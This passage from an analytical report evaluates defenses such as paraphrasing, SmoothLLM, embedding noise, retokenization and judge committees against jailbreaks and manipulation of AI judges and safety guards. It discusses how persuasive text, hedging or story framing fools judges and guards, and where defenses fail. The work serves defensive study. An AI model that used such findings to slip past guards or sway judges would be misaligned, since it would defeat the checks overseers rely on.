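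| Random mix of all seven | 8.7% | 46.7% | 47.3% | 22.7% | 68.2 | 56.9 |
| Mix chosen by the network | 4.0% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 10.0% | 84.4 | 67.4 |

The network's mix did best on everything except GCG, where SmoothLLM was slightly ahead. Results on GPT-3.5 were similar. PAIR's success rate fell from 76.0% to 6.7%, compared with 33.7% under SmoothLLM and 42.7% with one paraphrase. AlpacaEval fell from 94.8 to 87.3 and PIQA from 81.2 to 78.5, smaller losses than under either alternative.

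The network was trained on GCG and PAIR prompts, which gives it an advantage on those two attacks, but it also did well on PromptRS and AlpacaEval, which were new to it. Compared with ten summaries, it lowered the attack success rates by only one to five points but raised the AlpacaEval score by 21, so its main contribution was to avoid heavily rewriting harmless prompts.

Voting over ten paraphrases was hardly better than using one, except against DAN and GCG. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-3.5 wrote the single paraphrase and Vicuna wrote the ten. The result still makes sense, because the ten paraphrases were probably too similar for voting to help much. Ji and colleagues sampled each token only from the most likely candidates that together make up half the probability.

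Guessing would score 50% on PIQA, but SmoothLLM scored 25.6% and one paraphrase scored 34.8%. Worse physical reasoning alone wouldn't push scores that far below chance, so presumably many replies chose neither option, because the model refused, asked for clarification or answered a garbled question. A judge that failed in this way would return no usable grade.

### Why summaries stop attacks that paraphrases keep

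Many readable attacks surround a harmful request with a story or some other justification. A paraphrase has to keep all of this, while a summary keeps only what seems most important. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the attack set a request for help with mail fraud in a fictional world where crime is legal. The summary kept the request and the fictional character but dropped the sentence about crime being legal. If an attack depends on the dropped part, the model receives something close to a plain harmful request, which it has learned to refuse.

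Paraphrases also keep the content of many unreadable suffixes. Ji and colleagues checked 100 GCG prompts that Vicuna had paraphrased. Vicuna had left out the suffix in only 17. In the other 83, it had turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as a request for a cheerful tone or a particular output format. They then showed people a reply to one of two GCG prompts, along with paraphrases of both, and asked which prompt had produced the reply. People chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the paraphrases had captured something the model was responding to.

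This qualifies the idea that suffixes have no meaning that can survive rewriting. Most of the attacks still failed after paraphrasing, so the meaning alone was usually not enough to make the model comply. But a judge might be easier to influence. If the paraphraser turned the unreadable line in the physics answer into a fluent sentence about the grade, the judge would be reading an ordinary attempt to persuade it.

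### What a summary leaves to grade

The physics answer with the wrong kinetic energy formula deserved 5 out of 10, with 3 points for using conservation of energy and 2 for the algebra. Its summary might be "By conservation of energy, the ball lands at 14.2 m/s." This omits the formulas and algebra, so the judge can award only 3 points. A perfect answer would have the same summary, but with 20.1 m/s, and would get 5 points for the method and the final value. The gap between the two scores falls from 5 points to 2, unless the judge assumes that the missing steps were correct.

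Voting wouldn't restore the missing steps, because most of the ten summaries would leave out the same ones. Voting can also make a paraphraser's corrections more harmful. If the paraphraser fixes the formula and the final value in 70% of copies, the median of the ten scores is 10 about 85% of the time, so the student gets the undeserved grade more often than with a single paraphrase.

Ji and colleagues found a similar loss of detail when they tested how well Vicuna follows precise instructions. The model satisfied 46.8% of the requirements with no defense, 40.7% with ten paraphrases and 29.1% with ten summaries. In one example, the user asked for a film review in English and entirely in lower case, and the summary dropped the English requirement.

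A guard model may need particular words, though not every step of an argument. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, rendered harmful requests as images, transcribed the text and passed it to five guard models. When the transcripts were reworded first, the share of attacks blocked fell by 42 to 51 percentage points. With WildGuard, the transcripts contained 79.6% of the original requests' content words, and the reworded versions only 25.0%. After rewording, WildGuard blocked 42% of the attacks and 46% of the harmless requests, so its verdicts no longer distinguished between them. Ten rewordings of this kind would probably lose much the same words, and voting over the results would not recover them.

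### Adding noise to embeddings instead of text

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it then processes. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents RESTA, a method that adds random noise to the embeddings without changing the text.

1. Make ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and add different noise to each, changing only the user's part of the prompt.
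2. Have the model predict the next token of the reply from each copy.
3. Add the most common prediction to the reply and to all ten copies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reply has 20 tokens.
5. Let the model finish the reply normally, using the prompt without noise.

Twenty tokens can be enough because a reply that starts by refusing usually keeps refusing. The vote is on the tokens themselves, so RESTA needs no model to reword prompts or label replies. However, the operator needs access to the model's embeddings, which a text-only API doesn't provide.

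Hase and colleagues tried four kinds of noise. One of the best kept the direction of each embedding, which may carry much of the token's meaning, and changed only its length:

h(e) = e + z · e/‖e‖,

where e is the embedding, ‖e‖ its length and z a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The table shows results for this kind of noise on Vicuna-13B with static attacks. IFEval is a test of precise instructions. The AlpacaEval scores are lower than those in the earlier table because the replies competed against a stronger reference model.

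| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM, 10% swaps | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3 | 27.5 |

RESTA was better on all four measures, though only slightly on IFEval. With less noise (σ = 0.4), the model kept nearly all of its usefulness, scoring 60.5 on AlpacaEval and 44.4 on IFEval, but PAIR succeeded half the time. Hase and colleagues picked different settings for different attacks after seeing the results, while SmoothLLM ran at its defaults. The row for σ = 1.0 is the fairest comparison because it uses one setting for both attacks.

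The RESTA paper also combined the token vote with SmoothLLM's typos to find out whether the noise or the token vote mattered more. GCG then succeeded 44% of the time, so the token vote alone can't explain RESTA's results.

Whether RESTA would protect a judge depends on where the score appears in the reply. If the judge returns only a number, the ten noisy copies vote directly on the score. If it first writes a paragraph of reasoning, the vote covers only the opening sentence or so, and the judge then produces the rest of the reasoning and the score from the original submission, with the attack intact. An opening such as "The student begins by applying conservation of energy" does little to determine what follows, unlike a refusal. The platform could extend the vote to the whole reply, but this would take much more computation.

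### Newer models

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic smoothing and SmoothLLM on three commercial models from 2025. The paper introduces a rival defense, in which a guard model writes safety instructions for the chat model. The three attacks below all produce readable text. They were static, meaning that they were prepared against the undefended models, and they covered 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset.

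| Model | Attack or test | No defense | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | PAIR | 13.1% | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| | TAP | 15.6% | 14.7% | 4.7% |
| | AutoDAN-turbo | 10.0% | 10.9% | 4.4% |
| | AlpacaEval | 97.6 | 86.3 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | PAIR | 30.6% | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| | TAP | 29.1% | 20.9% | 19.7% |
| | AutoDAN-turbo | 29.4% | 22.8% | 17.2% |
| | AlpacaEval | 98.4 | 90.3 | 92.7 |
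| Claude 4.5 Haiku | PAIR | 2.2% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| | TAP | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| | AutoDAN-turbo | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| | AlpacaEval | 96.8 | 85.5 | 92.7 |

Semantic smoothing stopped more than half of the successful attacks on GPT-5-chat and between 28% and 41% of those on Gemini, depending on the attack. On Claude, the differences amounted to only a few requests. AlpacaEval scores fell by 4 to 11 points, so even these much stronger models gave worse answers to reworded prompts.

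Li, Hou and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with only one copy, so there was no real vote, and the SmoothLLM column is weak evidence of how the defense performs as designed. They also describe the rewritings in semantic smoothing as arbitrarily selected and don't mention the policy network, which might have reduced the loss on honest prompts. Their own defense did better on both GPT-5-chat and Gemini, but they had trained it on other prompts from HarmBench and AlpacaEval.

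Some of the paper's other figures are hard to believe. Self Defense checks the model's finished reply for harm, so it shouldn't be able to raise an attack's success rate. Yet the paper reports that one attack on Llama 3 succeeds 5.0% of the time without a defense and 37.8% of the time with Self Defense. The researchers may have measured the undefended model another way, but small differences in their tables still don't deserve much weight.

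Two other tests from 2026 were less favorable to semantic smoothing. Pratap and colleagues included it in their audit of readable attacks on six open models. Semantic smoothing assumes that rewriting can break an attack while keeping the meaning, and they conclude that these attacks violate that assumption because the harmful content is the meaning itself.

Zhang and colleagues used eleven attacks that express a request in another form, such as formal logic, program code or text inside an image. They counted a request as broken if any of the eleven succeeded. Without a defense, the attacks broke 89% of requests on one of the two models tested and 94% on the other. With semantic smoothing, they broke 81% with five copies and 83% with ten. Going from five copies to ten therefore slightly helped an attacker who can try all eleven attacks, even though it lowered the average success rate of a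 single attack from 23.5% to 22.0%. The average alone would suggest a small improvement.

### Counting the model calls

The table shows the work needed to grade one 260-token physics answer if the judge writes a 200-token verdict. It assumes that each method that uses several copies uses ten, and that paraphrases are as long as the original.

| Design | Rewriting calls | Judge runs | Extra calls | Tokens generated |
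|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0 | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| One paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 460 |
| SmoothLLM | 0 | 10 | 9 | 2,000 |
| Semantic smoothing | 10 | 10 | 19 | 4,600 |
| RESTA | 0 | 1 full, 10 short | 10 short | 380 |

With a chat model, SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing each need ten more calls to label the replies, bringing their extra calls to 19 and 29 respectively. The policy network adds one run of a much smaller model. RESTA generates few tokens because its ten noisy copies stop after the first 20, but the model still processes the submission eleven times.

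Rewriting is slow because the model has to generate each new copy token by token. On one graphics processor, Ji and colleagues measured an average of 0.71 seconds per attacked prompt for undefended Vicuna, 1.74 with one paraphrase, 7.76 with SmoothLLM using swaps, and 51.38 with semantic smoothing using the policy network. With four processors, semantic smoothing took 3.41 seconds, about fifteen times faster. Four times as many processors can't explain all of that speedup, so the two setups must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how many copies each processor handled at once.

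## Retokenizing answers before an AI judge scores them: the RobustJudge test

Li and colleagues tested retokenization on AI judges with RobustJudge, their framework for automatically running many attacks and defenses on such models. They first posted their paper in June 2025 and have since revised it. The current version covers eight defenses and 13 judge models, one more of each than the version that *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* summarizes.

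### A poor answer and a reference answer

To tell whether an attack has fooled a judge, the tester must already know how good each answer is. Li and colleagues took tasks with reference answers from existing datasets and had OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, write a deliberately poor answer to each task. People then checked that the poor answers had the intended faults. Each attack is meant to get the poor answer a better verdict.

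The judge either scores the poor answer alone, typically from 1 to 10 (pointwise scoring), or chooses between it and the reference (pairwise scoring). For pointwise scoring, Li and colleagues correct the change in score for any change in quality, and an attack succeeds if the result, called iSDR, is above zero:

iSDR = 0.1 × (score after − score before) − (quality after − quality before).

For translations, a separate program rates quality by comparing the text with the reference. If the judge's score rises from 3 to 4 and the quality doesn't change, the iSDR is 0.1.

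By this formula, an attack can also succeed without changing the judge's score. For example, an added line may make a translation less similar to the reference. If the quality falls by 0.05 and the judge still gives the answer a 3, iSDR is 0.05. That is reasonable if the judge should have lowered the score for the damaged text, but it can make a judge look easier to manipulate than it is. Across seven kinds of attack, GPT-5 had an average success rate of 82.82%, but its average iSDR was only 0.118, equivalent to a rise of little more than one point out of ten.

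### Eight defenses on translated text

The defense test uses machine translation between English and each of Chinese, German and Yoruba, in both directions. Three of the defenses are detectors that block suspicious answers. One measures perplexity over the whole text, another measures it in short windows, and the third uses a language model to check whether the answer looks like an attack.

The other five let every answer through to the judge. They are retokenization; delimiters, which mark where the submission begins and ends; sandwich prompting, which repeats the judge's task after the submission; an added instruction that warns the judge; and an adapted form of StruQ, which separates trusted instructions from the submission and filters out reserved markers. The table shows the average and standard deviation across the six directions.

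| Defense | Attack success left (%) | Benign utility kept (%) | Combined risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retokenization | 16.79 ± 3.30 | 29.67 ± 13.45 | 43.56 ± 7.39 |
| Windowed perplexity | 21.68 ± 8.51 | 40.00 ± 25.30 | 40.84 ± 11.17 |
| Language-model detector | 27.33 ± 10.62 | 66.67 ± 30.11 | 30.33 ± 11.73 |
| Perplexity | 27.71 ± 9.51 | 43.33 ± 23.38 | 42.19 ± 9.87 |
| StruQ, adapted | 59.81 ± 13.70 | 84.10 ± 3.98 | 37.86 ± 4.91 |
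| Delimiters | 61.10 ± 11.97 | 93.40 ± 5.38 | 33.85 ± 5.52 |
| Added instruction | 61.79 ± 13.24 | 92.97 ± 5.48 | 34.41 ± 5.92 |
| Sandwich prompting | 63.81 ± 11.35 | 92.20 ± 5.85 | 35.80 ± 6.25 |

Retokenization allowed the fewest successful attacks and needs no extra model call, but it also damaged honest evaluations the most. The language-model detector let more attacks through and needs one extra call per answer, but it kept more than twice as much utility. Delimiters, sandwich prompting and the added instruction hardly changed honest scores, though attacks succeeded slightly more often with them than without.

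For a detector, the utility column gives the share of honest inputs it accepts. For other defenses, it measures how closely the judge's scores on honest answers match its scores without the defense. A utility of 29.67% therefore doesn't mean that 29.67% of honest answers got the right grade. If retokenization lowered every honest score by two points, for example, the scores would match badly but the ranking would stay the same, so a platform that only needs a ranking would be unaffected.

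A detector's mistakes are also easier to catch than score drops caused by retokenization. When a detector wrongly blocks an honest translation, the platform can see the block and send the translation to a person. But nobody knows to check an answer whose score fell from 8 to 5 because it was retokenized.

Li and colleagues don't name the attacks or the judges behind this table. The paper also reports how far each defense lowered the attack success rate, so adding that reduction to the remaining rate gives the rate without a defense. The sum is 59.73% for seven of the eight defenses but 66.30% for StruQ, so the StruQ row either had a different baseline or contains an error. In the paper's main attack experiments, the strongest attack succeeded 94.55% of the time under pointwise scoring. If the defense test was pointwise too, as its reference to judge scores suggests, the 59.73% baseline is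 probably an average that includes some weaker attacks.

Some of the attacks followed fixed templates and others used a search, but Li and colleagues state that they did not test attackers who know which defense is in place. The 16.79% therefore applies only to static attacks, meaning those not adapted to the defense.

### Comparing the defenses with no defense

The combined risk is the plain average of the attack success that remains and the utility that is gone:

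risk = (attack success left + (100 − utility kept)) / 2.

This gives (16.79 + 70.33) / 2 = 43.56 for retokenization and (27.33 + 33.33) / 2 = 30.33 for the language-model detector, the lowest of the eight. Li and colleagues conclude that the detector offers the best balance.

The paper gives no such score for an undefended judge, but with an attack success rate of 59.73% and no loss of utility, the risk would be (59.73 + 0) / 2 = 29.87. By this measure, using no defense is no worse than the best of the eight defenses and clearly better than retokenization.

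With equal weights, a defense lowers the risk only if it reduces attack success by more percentage points than it reduces utility. The detector reduced attack success by 32.40 points and utility by 33.33, so it raised the risk slightly. Retokenization reduced attack success by 42.94 points and utility by 70.33. It would have had to keep at least 57% of benign utility to avoid raising the risk, but it kept just under 30%.

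The half-point difference between the detector and no defense is meaningless next to the detector's standard deviation of 11.73. Even the evidence for the 13-point gap between retokenization and the detector is not very strong, since a rough test that treats their results in the six directions as independent gives a p-value of about 0.05.

The detectors' utility figures may also be based on only ten honest texts per direction, although the dataset has 100 items for each. The averages and standard deviations of all three detectors fit acceptance rates that are exact multiples of 10% in every direction, as they would be with ten texts.

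The equal weights are also arbitrary. The table shows how the risk changes if an operator gives attack success a weight of w and lost utility a weight of 1 − w.

| Weight on attack success | No defense | Language-model detector | Retokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29.9 | 30.3 | 43.6 |
| 70% | 41.8 | 29.1 | 32.9 |
| 90% | 53.8 | 27.9 | 22.1 |

When an operator weighs successful attacks against lost utility, using no defense is best if attacks get up to about 51% of the weight, the detector is best from there to about 78%, and retokenization is best above that. Retokenization is therefore the best choice for an operator who cares nine times as much about successful attacks as about lost utility, but not for one who cares equally about both.

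A 90% weight on attacks is extreme when attacks are rare. If a successful attack and an honest error do equal harm, the weight on attacks should equal the share of submissions that contain one. Equal weights would then suit a platform where half of the submissions are attacks.

On the grading platform where 2% of submissions carried an attack, a successful attack would have to be about 50 times as harmful as an honest error for the detector to be better than no defense, and about 170 times as harmful for retokenization to be better than the detector. These figures indicate only an order of magnitude, because they count each lost point of utility as one honest error in a hundred, even though some scores may have moved only slightly.

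### Why fewer attacks succeeded

Retokenization removed 72% of the successful attacks. On chat models, it had worked best against unreadable suffixes and poorly against readable text, but the attacks that work on judges are mostly readable. In the main experiments on translation, the two strongest heuristic attacks used fixed templates, while attacks found by white-box or vocabulary search transferred so badly that their average iSDR was negative on all four judges. If the defense test used a similar mix of attacks, the fragility of strings found by search can't explain much of the drop.

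Readable attacks may depend on formatting that unusual tokens disturb. Alternatively, the judge may read all retokenized text less well and score it lower. Suppose a poor translation normally scores 3, an attack would raise it to 4, and retokenization takes two points off any text. The attacked translation then scores 2, so the attack has failed compared with the original 3, although it may have influenced the judge as much as before. The large loss of utility makes the second explanation plausible, but confirming it would require the judge's scores for retokenized answers without an attack.

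In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) manipulated the GPT-4 judge of AlpacaEval 2.0 into preferring one fixed text, which answered none of the questions, to a reference model's answers. Without a defense, the text's length-corrected win rate was 76.8%. When the researchers applied SmoothLLM's random changes to 20% of the characters, the win rate fell to zero with insertions, 0.1% with swaps and 28.9% with patches.

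The defense did very well against attacks, but it also hurt honest answers. When the researchers changed only 1.25% of the characters in GPT-4o's answers, its win rate dropped to nearly zero too, so they call the defense impractical.

The experiment seems to have altered only the submitted answer, not the one it was compared with. Altering 1.25% of the characters in a 2,000-character answer introduces 25 typos, and a judge can reasonably prefer an equally good answer without them. The manipulated text may also have lost because of its typos. It doesn't answer any question, so it should lose every comparison, and a judge that rejects anything with typos will reach the right verdict by accident.

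A fairer version would alter both answers to the same degree, so that the typos no longer favor one side. Similarly, if the platform retokenizes both answers in a comparison, a general tendency of the judge to mark down broken-up text largely cancels out. Pointwise scoring has no second answer to cancel it, but the platform could measure the average drop on honest work and add it back. That would correct a uniform shift, but not scores that rise for some answers and fall for others.

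### Why translation may be a hard case

The multilingual study of unusual tokenization found larger losses in languages that the tokenizer already splits into many pieces, probably including Yoruba. Chinese needs a much higher dropout rate than English for the same increase in tokens. In three of the six directions, the judged answer is not in English. Retokenization's utility had a standard deviation of 13.45, so the damage varied a good deal between directions.

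Judging a translation also means judging its wording. Zheng, Liu and colleagues suggested in their work on broken tokens that models process unusual token splits much like misspellings. A judge scoring fluency is supposed to take points off for misspellings, so it may penalize a retokenized translation for errors that aren't in the text. This is less likely when the judge is checking a number, such as whether the final speed of a falling ball is 20.1 meters per second.

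This table doesn't show results for other tasks, but the undefended success rates suggest how much there is to gain. Li and colleagues averaged these rates over three attacks and four judges in pairwise scoring. The second column is calculated by assuming that retokenization again removes 72% of the successful attacks. It shows how much utility retokenization would have to keep to break even with no defense at equal weights.

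| Task | Attack success, no defense | Utility needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Code summarization | 74.0% | 47% |
| Text summarization | 69.6% | 50% |
| Code generation | 61.7% | 56% |
| Code translation | 44.9% | 68% |
| Machine translation | 35.3% | 75% |
| Reasoning, mathematics, knowledge | 28.3% to 30.9% | 78% to 80% |

Summarization looks like the most promising task for retokenization. Attacks often succeed there, and a judge can assess whether a summary covers the main points even if it reads some words less well. Mathematics is less promising on average because fewer attacks succeed, but judges differ widely. Attacks on mathematics answers succeeded 6.8% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% with Mistral-7B, so an operator using Mistral-7B has far more to gain from a defense.

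The dropout rate matters too. The table has only one row for retokenization, so it can't show whether a lower rate would keep most of the protection and much more of the utility. The 2023 tests on chat models used four rates, and a test on judges could do the same, measuring the scores of honest answers at each rate.

### Changing the judge's instructions

An operator can also change the template that surrounds the submission instead of the submission itself. Li and colleagues found that a judge's robustness depends heavily on the template, and that the same template can help one judge and hurt another. Under the same attack on pairwise translation judging, Mistral-7B failed 37.50% of the time with a plain template and 96.25% with a more elaborate one from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Arena-Hard template reduced failures to zero.

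They then searched for a better template by changing one component at a time, such as the list of criteria or the request for an explanation. Averaged over three attacks, the new template cut Mistral-7B's failures from 61.67% under the Arena-Hard template to 17.50%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 15.42% to 3.61%. On OpenChat-3.5, the model used in the search, failures rose from 2.08% to 6.11%, although the paper says that the new template consistently outperforms the existing ones. Still, changing the template doesn't alter the answer, so it can't break a formula or garble a translation.

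Rewording alone is a different matter: in the experiments of Zheng, Pang and colleagues, paraphrasing the judge's instructions did not stop the manipulation.

### Several judges instead of several copies

Smoothing uses one judge to score several altered copies of an answer, while a committee uses several different judges to score the original and takes the majority verdict. If a student adds a persuasive sentence to the physics answer, the sentence remains readable in nearly every altered copy, so if it misleads the judge once, it will probably do so each time. In a committee of three, the sentence may mislead only one judge, and the other two can outvote it.

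In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested committees against an automated attack that can query its target up to 1,000 times. The attack counts as successful if it changes the score by at least two points or reverses a comparison.

| Judge | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% ± 6.1 |
| GPT-4 alone | 45.7% ± 6.9 |
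| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% ± 6.9 |
| Committee of 3 | 39.4% ± 6.8 |
| Committee of 5 | 26.8% ± 6.1 |
| Committee of 7 | 19.3% ± 5.5 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. The thesis stresses the fall from 73.8% to 19.3%, but 73.8% is the rate for the most vulnerable judge in the test. An operator could switch to the best single judge, Claude 3 Opus. A committee of three is not clearly better than Claude 3 Opus alone, but a committee of seven still cuts the rate by more than half.

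The results for five and seven judges match those in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), so the two works are not independent evidence. That paper also tested three simpler attacks, which succeeded 10.2% to 15.8% of the time against seven judges.

Maloyan points out that Condorcet's jury theorem, a familiar argument for committees, doesn't explain the results. Under the theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the committee grows if each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Most of the single judges were wrong more than half the time under attack. The thesis gives attack success rates for five single judges, including 72.3% for a larger Gemma model and 58.2% for Llama-3.2-3B. If those five formed a committee and the attack fooled each of them independently at its own rate, it would fool a majority about 66% of the time, but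 the measured rate for a committee of five was 26.8%.

Maloyan hypothesizes that partial transfer explains the protection, since an attack tailored to one judge only sometimes works on others. Between open models, 50.5% to 62.6% of attacks carried over. If so, the other judges help more because the attacker did not prepare for them than because they are harder to attack.

The committee's members therefore also have to differ. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports that committees of mixed model families were significantly more robust than those of one family, but the later thesis treats the evidence on single-family committees as preliminary and leaves open how much diversity is enough. Models trained on much the same text may share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, and an attack that exploits it can then fool the whole committee.

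A committee of judges harms honest submissions much less than retokenization did. Maloyan puts the loss of utility for seven judges at about 2%, but RobustJudge uses a different measure, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. Seven judges need about seven times the computation of one, but if they run in parallel, the delay grows by only about 8%.

Unlike a single score, the committee's votes also reveal disagreement between judges. Maloyan's design sends a submission to a person when too few judges agree on the verdict. Honest answers of middling quality will split the committee too, so the operator has to check how often honest answers do this before treating a split vote as a sign of an attack.

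## How harmless rewording and typos change the verdicts of safety judges, guards and probes

A preprocessing defense is safe for honest text only if the judge gives the same verdict before and after the change. Retokenization did badly on this in the RobustJudge test, keeping less than a third of the judge's benign utility on translations. Paraphrases and a few typos also change verdicts, though they seem much milder.

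### The same answers told as stories

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety judges, which label a chat model's answer harmful or harmless. They used 100 answers, half of them unsafe, from a dataset that three people had labeled. Another language model rewrote each answer three times, as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. When people labeled the rewritten answers, their agreement with the original labels was at least 0.99 in each style, so a good judge should have kept nearly all its verdicts.

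The story style hurt the judges' performance the most. The table shows the share of unsafe answers each judge missed and the share of safe answers it wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
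| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Three of the judges became more lenient, and Llama Guard became slightly stricter. Two points in the table represent only one answer, so the change in WildGuard, which missed five more answers, could be due to chance. HarmBench missed twelve more, which is very unlikely to be chance. Bulleted lists slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

Overall accuracy hides many of these changes. WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% on the stories, but it missed five more unsafe answers and wrongly flagged three fewer safe ones, so at least eight of its 100 verdicts had changed. At least 16 of the HarmBench judge's verdicts changed. To learn how a paraphraser affects a guard, an operator therefore has to compare individual verdicts before and after paraphrasing.

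A judge's accuracy on ordinary text also doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on deliberately altered text. When Eiras and colleagues surrounded unsafe answers with harmless text, WildGuard, which had been the most accurate judge before the change, labeled all 50 of them safe. Llama Guard missed 28% of them, and HarmBench's judge missed no more than before. A faithful paraphrase would keep the harmless text, so it might not prevent these errors.

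### Rewording aimed at the judge

Eiras and colleagues chose their styles without considering the judges' scores. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a rewriter to change judges' scores as a defense for chat models.

In many automated attacks, a program talks to the chat model, has its own AI judge score how harmful each reply is, and uses the scores to revise its next message. D-Judge rewords each reply before the attacker receives it, so that the reply means much the same but gets a higher harm score. The attacker then stops too early or builds on a message that wasn't working.

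Gong and colleagues built the training data from moderately harmful answers, because small changes in wording can change the verdict on these to safe or harmful. A language model rewrote each answer to sound more harmful in some versions and less harmful in others, and Llama Guard scored them. A separate model checked that the original and the rewrite each implied the other. Gong and colleagues then trained a rewriter with 4 billion parameters, first on pairs of these versions and then to prefer the version with the higher harm score.

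The table shows how often a rewrite passed the meaning check and also raised the judge's score on a five-point scale or, for Llama Guard, changed the label from safe to unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4 received instructions but no special training.

| Judge | GPT-4.1-mini as rewriter | GPT-5.4 as rewriter | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 48.6% | 7.3% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 16.3% | 67.9% |
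| GPT-5.4 | 53.5% | 16.0% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 21.6% | 63.6% |

These figures show that two wordings of the same meaning can get quite different scores, so the paraphraser's usual wording matters. They don't predict how often an ordinary paraphrase would change a verdict, because an ordinary paraphraser isn't trying to raise the score and most honest text is less sensitive to rewording than this. Gong and colleagues also trained a rewriter to lower the harm score, and instructed it to use hedges such as "might" and "in some cases". A cautious chat model may well add such hedges to a paraphrase unprompted, which would make a dangerous answer look safer to the guard.

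The rewrites may not have kept the original meaning. In one example, the original answer says that some people illegally download copyrighted material, and the rewrite tells the reader to do it. Llama Guard's estimated probability that the answer was unsafe rose from 47% to almost 100%. The two versions contain the same facts, but an instruction to break the law is arguably worse than a description of people breaking it, so there was some reason for the verdict to change.

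People compared 100 rewrites from the training data with the originals and judged whether each rewrite gave as much usable information. The published percentages imply that 75 did. The automatic check accepted 60 rewrites, including six that people had rejected, and rejected 21 that people considered faithful. A grading platform that added a check like this to its paraphraser would therefore still let through some answers whose content had changed, and would have to redo many faithful rewrites.

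D-Judge cut the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%. Paraphrasing the attacker's messages lowered it only to 54.6%, and SmoothLLM to 55.2%. When the attacker's judge was told that the replies might have been reworded and instructed to be strict, the strongest attack still succeeded only 17.0% of the time against D-Judge, the same as without the warning. Warning a judge about rewording may therefore do little to restore its original scores.

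D-Judge also lowered the scores of ordinary answers on MT-Bench, which an AI judge grades. The average fell from 8.99 to 8.34. The writing score fell from 9.65 to 8.25, while mathematics stayed at 6.80 and coding rose slightly. Results on IFEval, which a program grades, hardly changed. Gong and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench may underestimate the quality of the reworded answers, since the rewriter learned to influence judges.

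### Guard models and paraphrased answers

Direct tests of paraphrasing, retokenization or smoothing applied before a guard model are hard to find. Hase and colleagues list two smoothing methods for text classifiers, but the others they describe protect chat models. *DecipherGuard* (2025) presents a guard that stopped 94.05% of jailbreak prompts, including many that earlier guards had missed because the text was disguised. That rate does not cover honest inputs.

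The closest evidence comes from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which tested six guards from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families on paraphrased answers. Each guard scores an answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. In one example, a guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, so it labeled the second refusal unsafe.

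Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to write several paraphrases of each answer and discard those it classified as different in meaning. They then counted the answers for which at least one paraphrase changed the label.

| Score of the original answer | Answers with a changed label, range over six guards |
|---|---|
| Above 0.25 and below 0.75 (borderline) | 24% to 83% |
| 0.75 or higher (confidently safe) | 0.06% to 0.80% |
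| 0.25 or lower (confidently unsafe) | 36% to 75% |

The high rates for confidently unsafe answers are alarming because each change lets a flagged answer through. But several of them are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that few answers were in this group. Some of the paraphrases also changed more than the wording. One pair of supposedly equivalent sentences is "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" and "They should go back to their own country", but the shorter sentence is a familiar insult, and a guard can reasonably score it lower.

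The most important result for honest users is that paraphrasing in ordinary prose almost never changed the verdict on confidently safe answers, in contrast to borderline ones. But when Pinneri and Louizos rewrote confidently safe answers in odd styles, such as a pirate voice or legal jargon, between 6% and 49% of them had at least one changed label.

### A million honest inputs

Suppose a guard correctly labels a million harmless messages safe, but randomly altering a message changes the verdict to unsafe 3% of the time. If the guard judges only one altered copy of each message, it wrongly blocks 30,000 of them. Voting over several altered copies is meant to remove these occasional errors.

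With eleven copies and a majority vote, the guard blocks an honest message only if at least six copies get the wrong label. If each copy has an independent 3% chance of this, the formula for SmoothLLM's vote gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so the guard would be expected to block fewer than one honest message in a million.

This calculation assumes that every copy of every message has the same 3% chance, whatever happens to the other copies. In practice the chance depends on the message. A recipe for banana bread will get the same verdict however it is worded, while a question about lethal doses may score so close to the guard's threshold that any edit can change the verdict. If several copies of a message already have the wrong label, the message is probably borderline, and the next copy is much more likely to be mislabeled too.

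The table shows four ways to arrive at the same 3% average.

| Messages at risk | Chance per copy | Blocked with one copy | Blocked after an eleven-copy vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 3% | 30,000 | fewer than 1 |
| 100,000 | 30% | 30,000 | about 7,800 |
| 60,000 | 50% | 30,000 | 30,000 |
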